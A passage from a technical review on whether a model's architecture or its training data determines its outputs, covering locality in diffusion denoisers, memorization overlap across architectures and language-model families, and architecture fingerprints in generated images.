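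Different parts of the picture can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. If the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, the copying formula can generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local formula can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority color of its patch, and the number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

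The researchers gave trained networks and their formulas the same starting noises, 100 for each network. The table shows the median $r^2$ between the pixels of the two resulting images, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Network and training images | Local and equivariant | Local only | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
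| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| ResNet, celebrity faces | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, celebrity faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These predictions are very accurate for the networks without attention, although Kamb and Ganguli first chose the patch sizes to fit each trained network. For the network with attention, they reused the ResNet's patch sizes, which may account for part of its lower score. The attention network's pictures often looked like the mosaic, except that part of it formed a coherent object.

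The face results also show that architecture can change the output when the data and noise stay the same. Each pixel in the ResNet's estimate can depend on at most a 17-by-17 area of a 32-by-32 image, so the network can't determine the exact position of pixels near the center. The U-Net can use the whole image, including the borders, to determine each pixel's position. It produced better-structured faces than the ResNet, and the formula without equivariance predicted them better.

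Locality could also explain why both the networks and the formula sometimes produced trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of flaw in generated images. Late in the process, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment developed independently.

Locality doesn't seem to come only from convolution. The transformers that Niedoba and colleagues tested made the same kinds of errors as the U-Nets, even though attention connects every part of an image directly. The researchers also measured how strongly each output pixel of a U-Net responded to changes in each input pixel. Half of the total response came from a 3-by-3 patch at a noise level of 0.03, and from a 13-by-13 patch at a level of 30.

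In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the data are the source. They studied the best linear denoiser, which uses only the average training image $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D(x;\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This denoiser has no convolutional layers, but it turns out to be local in much the same way as trained networks are.

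An example with two pixels shows how this happens. Suppose each pixel and the noise have a variance of 1. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbors might, the formula estimates the first pixel with a weight of 0.37 on its own noisy value and 0.28 on the other's. If the correlation is only 0.1, as for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. The formula gives distant pixels little weight because they carry little information about the first. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, even the highly correlated neighbor gets a weight of only 0.04, so the useful area shrinks as the picture becomes clearer.

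Lukoianov and colleagues also found very different patterns on specialized datasets, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't set them. They conclude that architectures affect image quality but mainly capture the locality already present in the data.

The two accounts are compatible for ordinary photographs, where nearby pixels tend to be related. A convolutional network is local by design, which suits these images, and a transformer can learn the same local pattern from them. The accounts make different predictions when nearby pixels are unrelated, as in the scrambled faces of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. A learner without built-in locality could still learn the correlations between pixels that scrambling had moved apart, while a convolutional network has much more difficulty doing so.

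### A prediction from averages and covariances

Wang and colleagues used the same linear denoiser to explain their own result, in which U-Nets and transformers trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces made similar images from the same noise. If the sampler uses the linear denoiser at every step, a formula gives the finished image directly:

$$x_0=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma+\sigma_T^2I)^{-1/2}(x_T-\mu)$$

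Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The formula rescales the noise in each direction to match how much the training images vary in that direction. Suppose one direction is overall brightness, where the images have a standard deviation of 10 and the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80. Noise that is 80 above average in that direction becomes an image about 10 brighter than average. The starting noise therefore already determines roughly what the picture will look like.

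This formula has no term for the architecture. The two sets of faces had such similar averages and covariances that the formula gave almost identical images for both, and these resembled the images from all four networks. But on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, the formula's images looked noticeably worse than the networks' images, especially around edges.

Starting noises that brought the networks closer to the linear prediction also tended to produce closer agreement between networks trained on different halves. The correlation of 0.244 is clearly more than chance, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in agreement across starting noises.

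Wang and colleagues' experiment with mismatched faces provides stronger evidence. Networks trained on faces from opposite ends of a ranking agreed less than networks trained on random sets. The faces were ranked along the second-largest direction of variation, so the sets differed in the simple statistics that the formula uses. The result held for U-Nets and transformers with 3,000 faces per set, and for U-Nets with 10,000.

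So a mismatch in simple statistics can break the agreement. The experiment doesn't prove that matching them is enough to produce agreement, since faces from opposite ends of the ranking may differ in many other ways. A good test would be to train networks on two datasets with the same averages and covariances but different content.

The researchers then used random matrix theory, which describes how statistics such as covariances fluctuate from sample to sample, to predict where networks trained on different samples should disagree. For one step of linear denoising, the disagreement along a direction in which images have variance $\lambda$ is proportional to

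$$\frac{\lambda}{(\lambda+\kappa)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the variance of the noise, increased to account for the limited number of training images. With $\kappa=1$, this is 0.25 for a direction with variance 1, but only about 0.01 for a variance of 100 or 0.01. Models should therefore disagree about broad features when the noise is heavy and about fine details when it is light. A limited dataset also acts like extra noise, pulling details toward the average image. Faces from networks trained on 3,000 photographs did look smoother and closer to the average face.

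The theory partly predicted which starting noises would cause the most disagreement. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual results. But the networks disagreed much more than predicted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory underestimates variation in more flexible models and leaves out the biases of particular architectures.

### Why the same argument fails for GANs

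Two GANs can turn the same random code into different faces because rotating the codes makes no difference to training. The numbers in the code usually come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so rotating all the codes leaves their distribution unchanged. If $f(z)$ is the image that a GAN makes from the code $z$, and $R$ is a rotation, the generators $f(z)$ and $f(Rz)$ produce the same images equally often, and GAN training does not favor either. Rotating the codes makes no difference to VAE training either.

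A diffusion model also starts from noise that is the same in every direction, but its training covers every noise level between that and a clean image. A half-noisy face still has its eyes in particular pixels, and rotating it in the space of all possible images would generally turn it into something unlike any noisy face. The path from noise to image follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=-\sigma\,\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)$$

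where $p(x;\sigma)$ is the probability density of noisy images at level $\sigma$, and $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest. The data and the method of adding noise fix this density, so they also fix the path. For a finite training set, however, the exact path leads to a copy, and the equation doesn't determine how a network will generalize beyond it.

GANs may still learn more in common than their raw codes show. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that aligned the codes of different GANs trained on faces. After alignment, the same direction had a fairly consistent effect across the GANs, such as turning the face or changing the background.

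### How well the theories predict real networks

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared the rival accounts of diffusion. They generated images from 1,000 starting noises with each method and used $r^2$ to measure how well these images predicted those from a trained U-Net. This $r^2$ is negative when a method predicts worse than a constant would.

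| Method | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local only | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local and equivariant | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Niedoba and colleagues (2025), flexible patches | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
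| Niedoba and colleagues (2026) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Another trained U-Net | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The linear denoiser, which uses only averages and covariances, matched or beat every earlier patch theory on CIFAR-10 and animal faces. However, the flexible patches and the method of Lukoianov and colleagues had lower average squared error on CIFAR-10. The 2026 method scored highest on CIFAR-10, but the researchers tuned it on the outputs of a trained network, so it partly describes what such networks do.

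The other U-Net was a much better predictor than any of the theories. Trained networks evidently have something in common that none of these theories explains. Both networks in this comparison were U-Nets trained on the same images, so the similarity could come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

Patch theories are more accurate for networks that haven't finished training. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) tested them on U-Nets with attention and on diffusion transformers. The match was closest after about 10 to 30 passes through the training data, when the median $r^2$ was roughly 0.85 to 0.93, and then slowly declined. At that stage, U-Nets, transformers and the local formula all gave similar images from the same noise, even when the researchers used separate halves of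 the data. This fits the idea that networks of different design learn the same simple things first. The later decline doesn't prove that the architectures diverge, since they could all be learning the same more complicated structure.

Hunt and colleagues also derived a condition for copying. A patch-based model copies its training images if the noisy patch carries more information about the original image than the logarithm of the number of training images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 15.6 bits, just enough to single out one image. Below it, many training images remain plausible and the model blends them. Adding images raises the threshold, which helps explain why networks stop copying as their training sets grow.

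However, locality can't account for everything in a finished picture. If one part of an animal has stripes, a distant part should too, because both depend on whether the animal is a zebra. In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that an image's category explains at least a fixed share of the dependence between its distant parts. Under that assumption, they prove that local information can be insufficient only while the image is committing to a category. Patch theories are therefore likely to do worst at this stage, which is also where architectures with different ways of connecting distant regions have the most room to differ.

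Levine and Weiss argue that neither dataset statistics nor locality is a sufficient explanation, because their variants of one U-Net generated very different faces after training on the same 1,000 photographs. In their view, a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture's bias suits the images it is meant to generate.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a case where the bias didn't suit the data. They trained a U-Net on pictures of disks that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep these five kinds of variation and remove everything else. The U-Net fell short, apparently because it was biased toward wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, which work well for many other pictures. If other architectures have the same bias, they will agree with the U-Net about the disks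 even though the data support a better denoiser.

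## Whether different architectures memorize the same examples

A network can fit its training data partly by memorizing particular examples. If the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, different architectures trained on the same dataset should memorize the same examples. Whether they do depends on what "memorize" means, because researchers use the word in two quite different senses.

### Memorizing a label and memorizing a text

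Label memorization applies to classifiers. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it as the gain in the chance of a correct answer on an example that comes from having trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow S}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $h$ is a network from a random training run. The first run uses the whole training set $S$, and the second leaves out image $i$. Suppose networks that train on a blurry photograph of a bee label it correctly 98% of the time, and networks that don't train on it do so 18% of the time. The photograph's score is 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. A clear photograph that both groups label correctly scores about 0, even though the first group trained on it.

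A generative model has memorized a training example verbatim if it can reproduce it exactly. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) prompt a model with 50 tokens of a training text and have it generate the most probable token at each step. They count the text as memorized if the first 50 tokens it generates all match the original. Recalling a phone number from a list in the prompt is a different ability, because the number doesn't have to be stored in the model's weights.

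The two senses of memorization tend to apply to opposite kinds of examples. Classifiers memorize the labels of atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled images, which they would otherwise get wrong. Borkar and colleagues found that language models memorize highly predictable passages, and *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a similar tendency in image generators.

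One reason for the difference is that the verbatim test also counts text that a model could have predicted without training on it. For example, a model might correctly continue a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 even if that list wasn't in its training data. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes a measure that corrects for this, called counterfactual memorization. It compares a model's performance on a text with that of models trained without the text.

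### Which labels image classifiers memorize

Calculating label memorization directly would require retraining many times without each image in turn, which means millions of runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images. With 2,000 networks, each image is in about 1,400 training sets and missing from about 600, so the same networks provide a score for every image. The random error in a score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.024.

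They found that ResNet-50 had a score above 0.25 on 18,099 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. To compare two architectures, they took the set of images on which each scored above some threshold, then divided the number of images in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no images. They compared ResNet-50 with a second batch of ResNet-50s, and with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet.

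All the architectures memorized similar sets of images. The differences between them seemed to correspond to differences in accuracy, and Feldman and Zhang suggest that architecture may matter little when accuracy is similar.

They also looked for pairs of a training image and a test image where training on the first makes networks much more accurate on the second. They found 1,095 such pairs with one batch of 2,000 networks and 1,062 with another, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was therefore about 0.7 even though the architecture was the same, so a similarity of 0.7 between two architectures on this measure wouldn't show that they differ.

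The link with accuracy follows almost directly from the definition of the memorization score. These networks fit nearly all of their training labels, so an image's score is roughly 1 minus the chance that the network would classify it correctly without training on it. If one architecture would classify an unseen photograph correctly 60% of the time and a weaker one 40% of the time, their scores for it are about 0.4 and 0.6. The overlap in memorized labels is therefore largely the same finding as the overlap in test errors, and it adds little independent support to Betker's claim. The comparison also covered only four architectures, all of them convolutional.

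*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) includes transformers among the networks it studies, which learn from images without labels. It scores memorization by how much training on an image brings altered copies of that image closer together in the network's internal representation. With a training method called DINO, the average score on CIFAR-10 was 0.334 for a vision transformer and 0.327 for a ResNet-50. With another method, in which the network fills in images that are mostly hidden, the transformer averaged 0.307. The training method evidently affected the average more than the architecture did.

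But when the researchers compared the images each network memorized most, the closest matches were between networks that shared a training method or an architecture. So architecture seems to have some effect on which images a network memorizes.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) provides a random-seed baseline for the related question of whether networks forget the same training images. A network forgets an image if it labels it correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later. The study finetuned ResNet-18 and a small transformer on eye scans and on photographs of birds, and estimated a forgetting rate for each image.

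| Training images | Correlation between reruns of one architecture | Correlation between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Eye scans | 0.45 and 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 and 0.37 | 0.19 |

Random variation between runs lowers all of these correlations. The standard correction divides the correlation between architectures by the geometric mean of the two rerun correlations, which gives about 0.58 for the eye scans and 0.47 for the birds. If the architectures differed only by chance, the result would be close to 1. But the forgetting rates are a crude measure, because they come from fitting a smooth curve to each image's history, and for images that a network forgot, the curve fitted no better than a flat line.

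### The same memorized labels, but different behavior

Two networks can memorize the same examples and still behave differently on new ones. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that no general rule connected an image with its label. They trained a VGG-13, a ResNet-32 and two VGG-11 networks with different seeds until each predicted every training label correctly.

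They then generated images that the first VGG-11 assigned very strongly to one category and compared the other networks' predictions on them. All four networks gave nearly identical predictions after training on the true labels, but their predictions were very different after training on the random labels, even between the two VGG-11s. The networks grew less alike as the share of random labels increased. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, also found that convolutional networks trained on the same random labels disagree on test images.

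These networks all memorized the same training set in full, but they made different predictions on new images. Even networks with the same architecture disagreed when they were trained with different random seeds. Agreement between networks seems to require data with patterns that they can generalize.

### Planted secrets

Researchers can measure how much a language model memorizes by planting a secret in its training text, such as "the random number is" followed by nine random digits. They then rank all the possible numbers by the probability that the model gives them. The secret's exposure is

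$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets, here a billion, and the rank is the true number's position in the list. Exposure is about 30 if the true number comes first. If it is 20, the true number is roughly the thousandth most probable of the billion.

Early tests of this kind compared nine small networks, each with about 620,000 weights, trained on the same newspaper text. Some exposures are above 30 because the method estimates the rank from a fitted curve.

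| Architecture | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (four networks) | 1.16 to 1.18 | 35 to 38 |
| Convolutional (five networks) | 1.24 to 1.29 | 18 to 24 |

In related experiments, an attacker could always recover the secret number when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. By that measure, the secret would be at risk in the recurrent networks but not in the convolutional ones, though the recurrent networks were also better at predicting the text. Batch size mattered about as much as architecture. In a recurrent network with 200 units, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 examples raised exposure from 9.0 to 32.5 with almost no change in test loss.

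Exposure also varies between newer architectures. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) found large differences between models that predict where people will travel next.

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, did a similar test with image classifiers by adding a small letter to the corner of a single training image. They measured how much more a network's predictions changed when they added that letter to other images than when they added a random patch. On CIFAR-10, this measure averaged 0.38 in a DenseNet and 0.018 in a small convolutional network, counting only the images with clear memorization. The results varied considerably with the seed. The DenseNet was also more accurate, at about 92% compared with 72%.

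All these experiments measure how much each architecture memorizes. They don't show whether two architectures memorize the same secrets, and Hartley and Tsaftaris even planted the letter in different images for different architectures.

Membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set, come closer to answering that question. In *Bootstrap Aggregation for Point-based Generalized Membership Inference Attacks*, Felps, Schwickerath and colleagues (2020) built a separate attack for each training example by studying reference models trained with and without it. The attacks worked even when the reference models had a different architecture from the target. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) likewise found that attacks largely transfer between types of model,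 although some types are more vulnerable than others. These results suggest that training on an example leaves similar traces in the outputs of different architectures.

### Language models that share no memorized text

Borkar and colleagues' result seems to contradict this. They finetuned models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same million examples from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table shows how many of these examples each model memorized, with model sizes in billions of weights.

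| Family | Larger model | Memorized | Smaller model | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 | 0.33% | 1.4 | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 8.90% | 1 | 0.40% |
| Qwen-3 | 8 | 3.45% | 1.7 | 0.86% |

Models in the same family memorized many of the same examples. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights memorized 96% of the examples that the 1-billion model did, and the 12-billion model memorized about 80% of those that the 1.4-billion model did. Three runs of the 1.4-billion model with different seeds also shared a core of memorized examples. But models from different families had no memorized examples in common, among either the larger or the smaller models. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the inductive biases of each architecture, including its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

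An overlap of zero is less than chance alone would produce, though it would be some of the clearest evidence against Betker if it were right. Pythia 12B memorized about 3,327 of the million examples, and OLMo-2 7B memorized 8.90%. If the two sets were unrelated, about 3,327 × 0.089 = 296 examples would be in both. By the same calculation, Pythia 12B and Qwen-3 8B would share about 115 examples, and OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 8B about 3,070.

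The expected overlap should be even larger because all three families tended to memorize the same kind of text. Borkar and colleagues measured how far a file-compression program could shrink each example, and the memorized ones shrank much more than the rest. If all the examples memorized by Pythia 12B and OLMo-2 7B came from the most compressible fifth of the dataset, the two models would share about 1,480 by chance. They would be likely to share none only if the examples memorized by one model were much less likely to be memorized by the other.

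A likelier explanation is that the comparison used different stretches of text. Each family has its own tokenizer, so a 50-token prompt or answer can cover a different amount of text in each. If tokens average 4 characters in one family and 4.4 in another, the first model has to reproduce characters 201 to 400 of an example, while the second has to reproduce characters 221 to 440. Even if both models had memorized the whole example, their answers would be different strings.

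The paper doesn't explain how it matched examples across tokenizers, so this remains a conjecture. It would explain why the overlap disappears only between families, since models within a family normally share a tokenizer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) similarly warns that small differences in tokenization or wording make it unreliable to check whether an exact sequence was in the training data.

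Borkar and colleagues also found that when one family memorized an example, the other two assigned it low probability. This fits their explanation, but it is surprising because all three families had trained on those examples several times and the text was highly compressible. An error in matching the examples could have affected this test too.

They also report that the three families agree closely on which texts are simple, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the compression program processes the same text each time and only the number of tokens changes with the tokenizer. The three sets of numbers would be nearly the same even if the models had never been trained.

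Even if the zero is correct, it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. All three families are transformers, and they were pretrained on different data before they were trained on FineWeb. The smaller Pythia model made four passes through the examples, while the smaller OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models made five. The overlap within a family may come from similar pretraining as much as from shared architecture.

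The experiment provides better evidence about the training objective. Borkar and colleagues trained a copy of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to match the probabilities Pythia 12B gave to every possible next token, rather than only to predict the token that came next. The copy memorized 0.07% of the examples, compared with 0.17% under the ordinary objective. Across three runs with each objective, the models memorized 494 examples every time with the ordinary objective and never with the other. The architecture and text were the same, so what a model memorizes must also depend on something else, unless the larger model's probabilities count as part of the dataset.

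### How much different language models memorize

Other comparisons of language models suggest that the dataset strongly affects how much they memorize. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families by prompting each with 32 tokens from texts in its training data. The share of texts that a model completed exactly varied by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, had the highest share, at nearly 10%. Larger models memorized more within each family, and most families seemed to memorize texts made of similarly common tokens. But the models differed in both training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

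The dataset doesn't seem to fully determine how much text a model memorizes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found more near-copies of training text in the outputs of Pythia than in those of GPT-Neo, although both were trained on The Pile. Both models are transformers, so the difference could come from training settings.

The way a model generates text also affects how much memorized text it reveals. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, revealed much less memorized personal information than autoregressive models did. They also proved that generating text in more steps makes exact copying more likely, with one token at a time as the limiting case. Some differences between models might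 therefore come from the sampler rather than from what their weights contain.

One experiment gives some reason to expect transformers and state-space models to memorize similar texts. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a small Pythia model while keeping its attention weights fixed. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized about 40 tokens of it, 80% as many as when all its weights could change. Training only the attention weights was not enough to memorize the passage. The new memories evidently depended on the layers that process each token separately, which can be much the same in architectures that connect tokens differently. But the fixed attention weights had already been trained to process ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for memorization.

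### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study seems to have extracted memorized text from both a transformer and a state-space model trained on the same corpus. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) provides a good template for one. It trained two language models with different objectives, planted passages from old books in the training data a controlled number of times, and tested both models on those passages. The models performed almost equally well on eight standard tasks, so a difference in general ability couldn't easily explain a difference in memorization. A study of architectures could repeat this experiment with the same objective for both models and a different architecture for each.

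All the models would need to start from random weights, use the same tokenizer and see the passages in the same order. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that examples seen late in training tend to be easier to detect, so a difference in order could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Each architecture would also need to be trained with several seeds. Each run should leave out a random subset of the passages, as in Feldman and Zhang's method, to measure how well the models can complete a passage without having trained on it.

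The comparison should also use sets of equal size. Pythia 12B memorized so much less than OLMo-2 7B that the Jaccard similarity of their memorized sets couldn't have exceeded 0.04, even if OLMo-2 had memorized everything Pythia did. Researchers could rank a million passages by how much training on each one raised its probability, and compare the top 10,000 for each model. Unrelated models would share about 100 passages by chance. If two runs of Mamba shared 8,000 and a Mamba and a transformer shared 7,800, architecture would barely affect which passages a model memorizes. If the Mamba and the transformer shared only 3,000, the dataset alone clearly wouldn't determine what a model memorizes.

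## Traces of the architecture in generated images and text

Researchers can often tell which of two models trained on the same data made a particular picture, which would be impossible if the dataset alone determined a model's outputs. They look for a fingerprint, a statistical trace in the outputs that identifies the model or the type of model. A fingerprint is evidence against Betker's claim only if it comes from something other than the data, and even then it might come from the random choices of one training run rather than from the architecture.

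### How upsampling leaves a pattern

Image generators usually start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages, which is called upsampling. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain how a common upsampling method, transposed convolution, can leave a regular pattern in the image. Transposed convolution multiplies each number in the small grid by a set of weights and adds the results to a patch of the larger grid.

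Suppose the grid is a single row, each patch is three pixels wide, and the patches start two pixels apart. Neighboring patches overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel receives two contributions and the others receive one. If all the weights are 1, a uniform input of 1s produces the output 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

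A network could learn weights that cancel the pattern, but Odena and colleagues found that networks have difficulty cancelling it completely. The checkerboard appeared even in images from untrained networks with random weights, so it must come from the architecture and not the data. It disappeared when the researchers enlarged the grid by copying pixels and then applied an ordinary convolution.

Such patterns are easiest to find in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. The row 2, 1, 2, 1 is a constant 1.5 plus a wave that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5. This wave completes half a cycle per pixel, so the spectrum peaks at a frequency of 1/2. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels produces peaks at multiples of 1/8.

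Even without uneven overlap, transposed convolution can distort the spectrum, as Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) show in *Watch your Up-Convolution*. Doubling the length of a row this way amounts to inserting a zero after every value and then applying a filter. If $\hat a(f)$ is the spectrum of the original row, the spectrum after inserting the zeros is

$$\hat a^{up}(f)=\hat a(2f).$$

The spectrum of a row of pixels normally repeats every full cycle per pixel, but doubling the row's length by inserting a zero after each pixel makes it repeat every half cycle. A wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel in the new row therefore gains an equally strong copy at 0.4, which the filter that follows has to remove. A three-pixel filter with weights of 1/2, 1 and 1/2 multiplies a wave's strength by $1+\cos(2\pi f)$, which is 1.81 at 0.1 and 0.19 at 0.4, so the copy is still about a tenth as strong as the wave.

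Durall and colleagues tried to correct the distortion in a small test network by adding a penalty for unnatural spectra to its training objective. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters weren't enough, but three layers of 5-by-5 filters greatly reduced the distortion. Designers can therefore weaken this trace, but they may need larger filters as well as a different objective.

### From GANs to diffusion models and transformers

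Early work on these patterns focused on GANs. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, extended it to 15 generators, including diffusion models and autoregressive transformers. They removed most of the visible content from 1,000 images per generator, averaged the spectra of what was left, and found artifacts for every generator.

Some of these generators were latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image and then use a separate network, the decoder, to enlarge the result. Two had decoders that enlarge by a factor of 4, and both had peaks at multiples of 1/4, although one was trained on ImageNet and the other on celebrity faces. A third, whose decoder enlarges by a factor of 8, had peaks at multiples of 1/8.

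The third result is less clear, because some of that model's pattern may have come from its training data, which were photographs of churches from a collection called LSUN. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a grid, and Corvi and colleagues found that LSUN's bedroom photographs were all JPEGs with a visible grid. Two diffusion models trained on the bedroom photographs reproduced this grid, while models of the same two designs trained on ImageNet didn't. The same could have happened with the third model if the church photographs also had the grid.

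These patterns don't neatly separate convolutional networks from transformers either. DALL·E Mini and Taming Transformers, two autoregressive transformers trained on different images, left similar patterns and use the same kind of decoder. The diffusion transformer DiT, which also has a separate decoder, left a regular pattern too. The patterns may therefore reflect the decoder rather than the network that determines what the picture shows. This would fit an earlier finding by Corvi and colleagues, described in the review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025). They found distinct patterns in images from Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion, which have separate decoders, and weaker ones in images from ADM and DALL·E 2, which they list as plain U-Nets.

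### The architecture or the training run?

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, estimated a fingerprint for each of 20 GANs spanning three architectures. For each GAN, they filtered out the visible content of 512 images and averaged what remained. Averaging preserves any pattern the images share and shrinks the random part by a factor of about 23, the square root of 512. They then matched new images, including photographs from two real cameras, to the closest fingerprint, and 90.3% of the matches were correct.

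Images also correlated with the fingerprints of other GANs of the same architecture, though more weakly. This suggests that part of a fingerprint comes from the architecture and part from the individual network. But the GANs within each architecture had mostly learned from different images, so the part specific to each network could come from either the data or the training run.

To separate these causes, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained their own GANs in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, varying one thing at a time. For each comparison, they trained a classifier to identify whether an image was a real photograph or, if not, which GAN had generated it.

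| What differed | What stayed the same | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (four designs) | Training images and seed | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Training images | Architecture and seed | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Seed (ten runs) | Architecture and training images | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Guessing would give 20% in the first row and about 9% in the last. Two GANs trained with the same seed and data were indistinguishable, as expected, but the classifier could distinguish GANs even when only one of their 100,000 training images differed. A single image can teach a network very little, but Yu and colleagues suggest that it changes one update to the weights, after which the two training runs diverge.

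The first row may look like strong evidence that architecture matters, but the last row is the seed baseline, and it is almost as high. Accuracy also can't show how much more two architectures differ than two reruns do. For two equally common sources, the best possible classifier is right with probability

$$\frac{1+T}{2}$$

where $T$ is the total variation distance between their outputs. This is 0 if the sources produce every image equally often and 1 if they never produce the same image. An accuracy of 99% requires $T$ to be at least 0.98. If reruns are already that far apart, a change of architecture can hardly raise the score.

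A better test is whether a classifier can recognize the architecture of a network whose images were not in its training data. In *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on real photographs and images from four GANs, each with a different architecture, then tested them on images from other networks with the same generator designs. The table compares their method with the one from Yu and colleagues. Each cell gives two accuracies, the first for original GANs trained on faces and the second for those trained on bedrooms.

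| Networks tested | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The original networks | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 99.3% |
| New seeds (one architecture only) | 99.99% / 99.99% | 83.5% / 88.7% |
| New training objective | 99.5% / 99.9% | 87.1% / 89.3% |
| Finetuned on other images | 97.7% / 97.5% | 35.2% / 35.2% |
| Trained on the other dataset | 95.0% / 83.5% | 38.5% / 21.9% |

The older method evidently relied on traces of particular networks and their subject matter, and it did little better than guessing when the subject changed. Yang and colleagues designed their method to use only traces that are the same all over an image. They chose this approach after dividing images into 16 squares and training classifiers on squares from a single position.

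When four GANs differed only in seed, the classifier could tell them apart well at one position in the image but much less well at the others. It distinguished four architectures with more than 90% accuracy at every position. The trace of a training run therefore seems to vary with position, while the trace of an architecture is much the same throughout the image. The architecture's trace is probably consistent because a convolutional layer performs the same calculation at every position.

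The last row of the table is the best evidence here that the architecture leaves its own trace, because the classifier could usually identify the architecture even though both the network and its training images were new to it. Its mistakes also suggest which layers are responsible. It tended to confuse SNGAN with ProGAN, which uses the same upsampling method, and with InfoMaxGAN, which has the same blocks of layers but a different upsampling method.

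### Newer generators and compressed images

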